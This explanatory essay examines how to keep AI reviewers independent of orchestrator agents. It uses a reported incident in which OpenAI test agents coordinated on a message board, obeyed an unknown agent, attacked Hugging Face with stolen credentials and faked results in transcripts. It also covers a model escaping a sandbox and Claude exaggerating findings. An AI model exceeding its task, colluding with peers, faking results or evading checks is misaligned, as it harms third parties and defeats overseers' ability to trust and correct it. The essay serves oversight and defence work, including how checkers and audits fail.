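The agents often recognised that their task did not allow what they were doing. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It used the other agents' behaviour as an excuse, even though none of them had ordered it to do anything.

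A few agents refused or held back. One decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the company's stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked for the board's consent. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had opened the way into Hugging Face, so an agent could object to one step and still take part in the attack.

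These refusals had little effect on the outcome. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others carried on in their place. If each of 100 agents independently refuses a harmful step 90% of the time, the chance that at least one will take it is over 99.99%. Agents in a large group that can share the work must therefore refuse far more reliably than a single agent to keep the risk equally low.

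No agent warned a person, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases across all the transcripts in which an agent considered it. Some agents decided that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as a reasonable authority. A reviewer that reports only to an orchestrator could make a similar mistake by assuming that telling the orchestrator is enough.

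### How close this is to an orchestrator and its reviewer

The agents ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI wanted to measure their full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The OpenAI technical report on the incident says that the production system prompts and automatic review were also missing, and claims that OpenAI's production guardrails would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues did not test this claim, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

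Some security monitoring was running, but staff did not act on all of its warnings. On June 27, an alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using an improvised message board, but staff decided they did not need to stop it. The agents overloaded the shared service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber testing on July 7, when the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand how significant the messages were. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that an OpenAI team had already noticed message-board activity in late May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

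A more basic difference from the password job is that OpenAI had not put PHASEONE[big] in charge of anyone, and PHASEONE[big] had no reviewer that it could instruct or choose. The agents wanted to fool a scorer rather than collude with it. The incident shows that agents will organise to defeat a check, and that some will take orders from an agent they don't know, but it provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would knowingly approve bad work for its orchestrator.

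Such incidents suggest that a developer cannot assume the orchestrator will be the only agent giving orders. If subagents can reach one another through a shared service, another agent may start assigning work, and the official orchestrator might not know.

### Whether training taught the agents to defer

According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that subagent training made the agents more deferential, and this may well be right. A model trained to carry out an orchestrator's tasks may not check whether the sender has any authority, and an assignment from PHASEONE[big] would have looked much like a legitimate one.

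OpenAI's technical report supports part of this explanation. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for "persistence and multiagent collaboration" and never intended to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they treated other agents' requests as instructions. The investigators did not look into this because their agreement with OpenAI did not cover questions about training.

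Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI on training models to cooperate, has since discussed that training in several interviews, given in September 2026 and summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI. He said that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve objectives together. Earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone, and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. Something must therefore have changed before hundreds of models could work together on a message board. Brown mainly credits their greater general ability, which would weaken the case that training was the cause.

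Agents can also cooperate without deferring to each other. An agent may share its discoveries because it expects to benefit or wants the others to succeed. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table joined the attack partly because of an assignment or the division of labour, whereas nearly all wanted to learn about the scorer. Recruiters had to argue with some agents, and a few of those hesitated or held back. However, one recruit wrote that "we should obey collective", and many agents joined a project without considering whether it would help with their own task. According to Engadget, OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the main causes of the incident, but this describes what happened and doesn't show that subagent training was responsible.

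OpenAI's report contains another possible explanation. Agents had been leaving messages for one another during training since May, and the internal model was in training then. If agents that used a message board solved more tasks, training could have rewarded them for looking for one and trusting what they found there. The model would then have learned its behaviour from a flaw in the training environment rather than from training to be a good subagent. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Closing the unintended message channel would help if the flaw was the cause, but if subagent training was the cause, OpenAI would have to change that training.

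The internal model dominated the board, but this could be because OpenAI ran more copies of it or gave them more time. People outside OpenAI don't know how many agents of each kind were working on impossible tasks, so they can't calculate which of the two models was more likely to join.

For a direct test, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether they received subagent training. They would then give both impossible tasks, let them find requests from an unknown agent, and compare how often they complied. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a test. Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

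### Investigating with one of the models involved

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents often managed large groups of subagents and produced well over 1,000 pages of reports. The investigators were in much the same position as a developer who delegates a large job to an orchestrator and has to rely on its summary.

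They report that the model made mistakes they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They cannot rule out that it lied, because it had already cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading the transcripts might have prompted it to side with them again. They saw no specific case of lying but are not confident that they would have recognised one.

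One example shows how hard it was to check the model with another copy of itself. An agent in the attack had submitted malicious code to a Hugging Face project with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it was even more lenient. It said the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the attacking agent had obtained the message board's approval. Neither analysis agent appeared to be lying, and either leniency or a mistake shared by the two copies could explain the result.

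The investigators made several checks that relied less on the model's judgement. They read many messages and some parts of the transcripts themselves, choosing some of those parts at random, and interviewed OpenAI researchers. To test whether their records were complete, they took 100 random messages and had an analysis agent search for the actions that produced them. The agent found the actions for 93 messages and probably identified who wrote another six. The investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions and found their own estimates were within a few minutes.

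These checks make some findings more reliable than others. A person can confirm that PHASEONE[big] gave an order by reading the message, without relying on GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate that PHASEONE[big] sent 10% of assignments depends partly on how GPT-5.6 Sol classified messages, and Wijk and colleagues call it uncertain. The weakest findings are that something was rare or absent, for example that agents rarely tried to deceive people. If the model overlooked or concealed such cases, a person who read only the passages it selected would not see them.

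The search for faked results shows that this is a practical problem. An earlier scan for deception missed them, and the investigators found them only after further work on the transcripts. Even the later scan missed some, including a test by PHASEONE10841, so the true share of altered transcripts is probably somewhat above 7%. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis might have reduced the risk of shared mistakes, or of one copy protecting another, but the report mentions no such check.

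OpenAI also influenced what the investigators could see and publish. It chose the period they examined, supplied the data and removed some details to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI later estimated that the first 285 or so transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. When Wijk and colleagues pointed out this kind of gap, OpenAI invited them back and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they considered how their report might affect other companies' willingness to invite investigators, and that this influenced some of the wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

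OpenAI's own account is less useful for judging the agents' motives. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that it quotes almost none of the models' reasoning. The main evidence of why an agent accepted an order is the set of excerpts that Wijk and colleagues published. OpenAI allowed 30 of these to appear in their original wording. Future investigations will also need records that agents cannot alter.

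### When people direct the agents

An earlier attack had a much clearer chain of command. In November 2025, Anthropic reported on an espionage campaign by a group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group's operators chose about 30 targets and built a system around Claude Code that divided the attacks among subagents. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important points, such as when deciding whether to proceed with a break-in.

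The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and gave it small tasks that looked harmless on their own. A subagent that sees only its own part of an attack can contribute without detecting the attack. The operators deliberately exploited this loss of context, which Shen and colleagues also saw in their software teams.

The July agents, by contrast, often knew that their actions were out of scope, and no person had told them to take those actions. Better information about the purpose of the work might have led some of GTG-1002's subagents to refuse, but it would have made little difference in July. GTG-1002 is evidence that whoever writes the instructions can misuse honest subagents, but not that the subagents colluded. GTG-1002's operators also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or made up credentials.

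In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported that agents had coordinated across test runs during its cyber testing, a case closer to the one at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues cite the report as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If so, the behaviour does not depend on how OpenAI in particular trained its internal model. It could still come from training that several companies share, because Anthropic, for one, is also developing models that work in groups.

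## Ways to keep checks independent of the orchestrator

Most developers cannot change how AI companies train their models, but they can limit how much control an orchestrator has over the checks on its work. Five questions show where that control lies:

- Who writes the check's instructions?
- Who chooses the checker and decides when it runs?
- What does the checker read?
- Who can switch it off or overrule it?
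- Who receives its report?

Suppose that Claude, the orchestrator in the password job, is the answer to all five. The developer could redesign the review so that Claude is the answer to none:

| | Claude controls the review | The developer controls the review |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Claude writes the reviewer's definition and task message | The developer writes a review policy in a file that no agent can edit |
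| Choice | Claude picks the model and decides whether to have a review | The shop's build system starts the same reviewer for every change |
| Reading | Claude's account of the job, and the edited file | The developer's own messages, the full change and the rest of the code |
| Overruling | Claude can ignore the verdict or start another reviewer | Only the developer can release a change that the reviewer rejects |
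| Report | Claude reads it and passes on what it thinks matters | The developer gets the full report, and Claude gets a copy |

In the first version, the reviewer never learns that the shop has a mobile app. In the second, it reads the developer's message mentioning the app and can search the code for where the app accepts reset links. If it finds the gap, the developer hears about it even if Claude thinks it is too minor to mention.

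The redesign removes the bad instruction, but the new reviewer could still be lenient or share the author's mistaken assumption. Collusion becomes harder because the author can now communicate with the reviewer only through the code, though copies of the same model might be able to collude without exchanging messages. One bad answer can also defeat the check even if the other four are good. For example, if only Claude receives the report, it can leave the reviewer's objection out of its summary.

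### Letting the software start the review

A build system, which assembles and tests each change before it goes live, can start a review without Claude's involvement, so Claude can't skip the review, pick a lenient reviewer, or ask five reviewers and report only the one that approved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for separating the agent and reviewer roles at OpenAI. An agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, and a reviewer with one narrow job is easier to test and improve.

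AI review of AI-written code still seems uncommon in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found AI reviews on 8.8% of 2.8 million pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) made by coding agents. The true share may be higher, because the study's method misses reviews that leave no recognisable signature.

Having the software review every change, including trivial ones, costs money, but reviews of small changes are cheap. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review patches for Django, a widely used web framework. At list prices, a review cost about 9 cents on average with Opus, the largest model, and less than half a cent with Haiku, the smallest. These figures exclude the cost of the machines on which the reviewers ran the code.

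More seriously, an agent can keep revising its work until the reviewer happens to miss the fault. Limiting the number of attempts helps. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated checker allows or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a person takes over the decision after the checker refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's Codex has a similar limit. Both limits apply to permission to act, so a developer who adds a code review would have to set a separate limit for it.

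### Giving the reviewer the original records

A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally appear. As Anthropic explains, the task therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent, even if the user never asked for it. A reviewer that is given only what the orchestrator wrote has the same problem. The software can fix this by copying the user's own messages and the actual changes into the reviewer's context.

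The checker in auto mode works on this principle. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but the software removes Claude's explanations and tool results so that Claude cannot persuade the checker to approve an action. When Anthropic tested other combinations, adding the explanations and results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The checker missed the fewest of these when it saw only the actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. This ranking is tentative because Anthropic gives no figures for the comparisons and the set of real cases had only 52 actions.

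Evidence also suggests that reviewers rarely repair a bad plan. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the work. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A critic that checks the work only against the plan will not notice what the plan left out.

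A checker can also have too little information. If the user never named a particular job on a server, the input to auto mode's checker doesn't show whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up. The checker also can't interpret a bare "yes" from the developer without the question Claude asked. OpenAI gives its reviewer more information. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer in Codex gets a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Neither company has published a test of the two approaches on the same model.

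Reid and colleagues suggest an easier but partial fix, in which agents pass work on through a form with required fields. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent in plain prose for a trip to Sydney. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, it would have seen that the departure airport was blank and asked. A field for "parts of the product affected" might have reminded Claude of the mobile app. Because Claude would still fill in the form, this helps with an orchestrator that forgets things but not with one that is trying to get an approval.

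### Starting with a fresh context

The reviewer should also start outside the conversation that produced the work, because Khullar and colleagues found that models tend to judge their own patches too leniently within it. This is the easiest change in this section, since the developer doesn't need a second supplier or a new model. The main drawback is that the reviewer has to read the code again.

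A reviewer with a fresh context may object to something the developer had agreed to, such as a reset link expiring after only one hour. The developer's messages should prevent most of these objections, and the rest are usually easy to dismiss.

### Using another model family

A fresh context does not remove mistakes that the author and reviewer share. A reviewer from another model family should catch more of them, but the error correlations described earlier suggest the gain may be small. A mixed group can also settle on the same falsehood. Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When a Claude model was asked to look up the list, it created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts, and the other agents took the file as proof that the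 list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Buying a reviewer from another company does not guarantee a different model, because products from different companies can run on the same one. The GitHub study compares products, so it gives little evidence about model families. Of the four products that both write and review code, three left 58 to 65% more comments on average on their own pull requests. We would not expect this if they went easy on their own code, but the difference came mostly from a few pull requests with many comments. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not measure whether the comments were right.

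Using a checker from a different model family requires a second contract and lets another company read the code. The other model may also be worse at checking, which could outweigh the benefit of using a different family.

### Tests and permission limits

A reviewer's explanation can't change the result of an ordinary test. If the shop had a test that opened an hour-old link in the mobile app, the flawed change would fail it, whatever Claude and the reviewer believed. But someone has to think of the test, and agents must not be able to edit it.

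Tests miss many errors in practice. Shen, Zhang and Wang counted 14,446 coding-agent patches that had passed the usual tests for a public set of software issues. Stronger tests rejected 18.6% of them, although some of those tests may check for more than the issue required. Having an AI write more tests only partly solves this. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that when an AI-written test is wrong, generating more tests does not reliably expose the error.

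Permission limits instead make some actions impossible. For example, Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that the operating system enforces, and has no network access by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. For its own staff, OpenAI requires the sandbox and lets Codex reach only expected internet addresses without approval. An orchestrator cannot bypass such limits by persuasion, and they cost almost nothing to run.

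These limits are crude, though. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that a permission rule can block a command, a file path or a web domain, but it cannot inspect content, so it cannot enforce an instruction such as "never commit secrets". A permission rule would not have helped the shop either, since Claude was supposed to change the website's code. A sandbox can also have weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour finding one, and then published results that it had orders to post only on an internal channel.

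### Logs that agents cannot change

Some of the July agents faked results in their own transcripts. A log is more trustworthy if the surrounding software writes it and sends it to storage that the agents cannot reach. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent its own identity and recording its actions, messages and intermediate results under that identity. If several agents share a login, nobody can tell from the log which of them approved a change.

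Codex keeps the transcripts of its automatic reviews in a folder on the user's machine. Its sandbox normally prevents it from writing there, but users can turn that protection off. Storing a second copy on another machine would cost little, but the copy might contain passwords or customer data that the developer would then have to protect.

A log doesn't stop anything by itself. Even with a complete record of the password job, someone would have to read it to learn that Claude left out the app. Search and summary tools make long logs easier to read, but if those tools run on the orchestrator's model, the developer is again relying on that model.

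### Reports that go straight to a person

None of the July agents warned a person. If a reviewer's report automatically goes to the developer, the reviewer does not have to decide whether to warn a person. The orchestrator can still receive a copy and fix the problem.

However, people may not read what they receive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work and approved or refused requests. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

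The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better. But users of Claude Code also approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. Part of the difference must be that most requests are harmless and that people have opinions about plans. Still, it suggests that a developer will pay more attention to one report on a finished change than to a hundred permission requests.

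An automated reviewer can limit how often the user is interrupted. In an example that Trębacz and colleagues base on OpenAI's internal use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 720 would normally need a person's approval. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so the user gets only three questions.

### When the independent reviewer is worse

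An independent reviewer can be weaker than the orchestrator, know less about the job, and reject good work. The study by Shen, Zhang and Wang shows how much this matters, because its reviewers had most of the advantages recommended above. Each started in a fresh container with the original problem description, the full code and the ability to run tests, but no messages from the patch's author.

The researchers used 90 patches written by AI agents, all of which had passed the usual tests. They classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stronger tests, and 35 as correct. Three models reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. These are the shares of wrong patches that they accepted:

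| Reviewer | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting accepted nearly half of the wrong patches. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the description may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. All the patches came from one project, and the researchers registered their plan in advance only for Opus. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews code in this way, though the result is unfavourable to the tool.

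Across all nine settings, including medium effort, the reviewers rejected 41% of wrong patches and 9% of correct ones. If 167 of every 1,000 changes are wrong, roughly the rate the researchers found for Django, a reviewer with these rejection rates would stop 69 wrong changes and block 71 correct ones. The share of wrong changes among those it accepts would fall from 16.7% to 11.4%, but about half of its rejections would be false alarms.

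Stricter instructions help a reviewer catch more faults but also lead to more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, instructing the reviewer to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the number of defects caught over eight readings of the code from 33 to 67 out of 110. The false alarm rate rose by 20.7 percentage points. With the same 167 wrong changes in 1,000, the reviewer would find about 52 more faults and block about 172 more good changes, which is more than three extra false alarms for each extra fault found.

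A second check can remove many false alarms, but it can also let more dangerous actions through. The first stage of auto mode's checker is quick and errs towards flagging actions, including 8.5% of harmless ones. A second stage then reasons about the flagged actions, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on 52 cases, so the true figure could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

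If the reviewer knows too little, the orchestrator can supply the missing facts without taking over the review. The reviewer could give a first verdict based on the original records, then read the orchestrator's explanation and give a second. The developer would see both verdicts and could spot where the explanation had turned a rejection into an approval. It isn't clear how easily an explanation would sway a reviewer. Shen, Zhang and Wang plan to test the effect of a note from the patch's author in a later study.

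A weaker reviewer is a bigger problem, because it can easily cancel out the advantage of a different family. Suppose a first reviewer misses 20% of flaws and the developer wants to add a second. If the two reviewers miss shares *p* and *r* of flaws, with a correlation of *ρ*, both miss a share

*pr* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *r*)).

With the correlations that Josef Chen measured on the easier tests, 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families, the results are:

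| Second reviewer | Its own misses | Flaws that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 12.5% |
| Another family, equally good | 20% | 11.4% |
| Another family, weaker | 40% | 17.0% |

On these figures, the outsider is the better choice only if it misses fewer than about 23% of flaws. The correlations come from exam-style questions, so the exact threshold is unreliable, but the general point probably holds. A much weaker outsider is worth choosing only to guard against something other than ordinary mistakes, such as a model protecting its own copies.

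A same-model reviewer is therefore still worth having when the alternative is a much weaker model or no review. It is most useful for catching mistakes that the model would recognise on a second reading. The software should start the reviewer in a fresh context and give it the original request. A same-model reviewer is a poor choice as the only check on a change that could do serious harm. One option is to have the strong same-model reviewer check every change and an outside reviewer also check the dangerous ones.

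### How much random audits catch

Even with these AI reviewers, a person still needs to check some of the work. The person can choose tasks at random, as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution readings, so that the orchestrator cannot know which ones will be checked.

Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of all tasks and recognises a bad act with probability *r* when looking at one. If there are *n* bad acts in separate tasks, the chance of catching at least one is

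1 − (1 − *ar*)^*n*.

If an auditor checks 2% of tasks and always recognises a bad act, the chance of catching at least one of 50 bad acts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the auditor recognises only half of the bad acts they check, the chance drops to 39%, and they would have to check 4% of tasks to bring it back to 64%.

| Bad acts | Auditor recognises all | Recognises half | Recognises 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
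| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 3% |
| 50 | 64% | 39% | 13% |

The last column uses the testers' rate from Anthropic's study. That rate is probably too pessimistic for an auditor who has time to examine a whole task, but it shows that audits are nearly useless if the auditor just clicks through them.

The formula assumes that the auditor has a separate chance of recognising each act. If the orchestrator does the same thing 50 times, the auditor may recognise it every time or never. If both are equally likely, the probability of catching the orchestrator is half of 64%, or 32%.

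Even a 64% chance of catching at least one bad act gives limited protection, because the auditor will on average find only one of the 50, after it has happened. That discovery has to set off a search for the others. Audits are good at revealing repeated bad acts but, as the table's first row shows, bad at preventing a single disaster.

Auditing risky tasks more often makes better use of the auditor's time. Suppose a tenth of tasks are risky and contain all the bad acts. An auditor with time to check 2% of all tasks could instead check 20% of the risky ones, which would raise the chance of catching at least one of ten bad acts from 18% to 89%. But the orchestrator must not decide which tasks count as risky, and some audits should still cover the other tasks.

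Organisations can measure how many faults their auditors recognise by planting known ones among the tasks, as Reid and colleagues recommend. They need to plant many to get a precise estimate. If an auditor finds ten out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The true rate behind the 39% in the table could be anywhere from 26% to 51%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they do

Both companies now sell coding agents with a separate AI check on risky actions. The five questions have better answers here than in the first version of the password job:

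| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Anthropic's template, with rules that users can add | OpenAI's policy, which organisations or users can change |
| Choice | The software runs the check before risky actions, and when work goes to a subagent or comes back | The software runs the check when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary |
| Reading | The user's messages and the agent's actions | A shortened transcript and the request |
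| Overruling | The user can leave auto mode | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer may still refuse |
| Report | Goes to the agent, and to a person after repeated refusals | Goes to the agent, and repeated refusals end its turn with a warning |

The check in the last row is the weakest. When a subagent finishes, auto mode's checker reviews everything the subagent did, but if it finds a problem, it only adds a warning for the agent that started the subagent. An orchestrator trying to get the work through could ignore the warning. The check before delegation is stronger because it can block the task.

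Both checks also screen for danger rather than bad work. Auto mode lets agents edit project files without a check, and Auto-review doesn't cover anything the sandbox already allows, so neither would have examined the change to the shop's reset links. Both companies' 2026 accounts describe checkers that run on the company's own models, so a developer who wants a checker from another model family has to add one.

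Most of the supporting figures come from the companies themselves. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of false alarms was measured on 10,000 actions by Anthropic's employees. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests from OpenAI's internal use and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. They warn that the system does not guarantee security and is not meant to protect against a model that hides its intentions. Auto-review's code is open source, but outsiders cannot check the internal figures.

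Anthropic arranged two outside tests. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, and the share that got through fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Some of the improvement was on attacks that Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, so it did not come only from tuning the checker to known attacks.

In the other test, Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the checker works, because even without the checker, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models.

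The same test supports the competing product more strongly. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. Some of that reduction may come from the sandbox, which full access switches off. Anthropic commissioned and published both tests. Neither covered an orchestrator that tries to get bad work approved. Anthropic's study of human testers also lacks outside confirmation, although a research vendor ran it.

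OpenAI has also begun to monitor whole sequences of actions, after the internal model mentioned earlier kept looking for ways around restrictions, sometimes through steps that each seemed acceptable. The new monitor follows the session as it develops and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This answers the fifth question better than Auto-review does. It could also help with an orchestrator that spreads a harmful job over several subagents, if the monitor follows all of them, but OpenAI does not say whether it does.

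To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and those they missed were minor. It gives no numbers, and no outsider has confirmed the result. A monitor also helps only where the company turns it on. About a week before OpenAI published this on July 20, its agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that ran without many of the usual safeguards.

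### What the Australian report recommends

The Australian government's report of August 2026 comes from outside the AI companies. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote it for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It recommends controls to organisations that run AI agents, but it makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything.

Several ways to keep checks independent of the orchestrator are design choices described above, such as mixing model families, keeping full logs and using structured forms. The report also recommends checking the final result against the user's original request, since the whole job can fail even when each agent does its own part correctly. That check would suit the password job, where the product was flawed even though the website was fine.

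An agent without permission to do something may ask another agent that has it, and the second agent may assume that the request is legitimate. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to give each subagent only the permissions its task needs, and to check again at every sensitive action that a person with authority has approved it. Agents such as those that took orders from PHASEONE[big] would then need a person's approval for sensitive actions, not just another agent's instruction.

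The report suggests that each reviewer in a group answer before seeing what the others think. It also advises developers to keep monitors' scores out of agents' training, because agents rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to evade it. For human reviewers, it recommends a maximum workload, beyond which the system slows down or brings in more people. It also recommends giving them the power to stop agents and undo their actions.

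The report draws on published research for many of these controls, but it does not test them together or estimate how much each would reduce failures. It is most convincing on practices that organisations already use for people and ordinary software, such as narrow permissions and separate identities. The evidence for its advice on AI reviewers is newer and more limited.

Reid and colleagues recommend that when an orchestrator shuts down, its subagents shut down too, so that none keep running unsupervised. This is sensible for agents doing the work, but if the reviewer is one of those subagents, the shutdown would also end the review. The reviewer therefore has to run outside the group of agents that shut down with the orchestrator.
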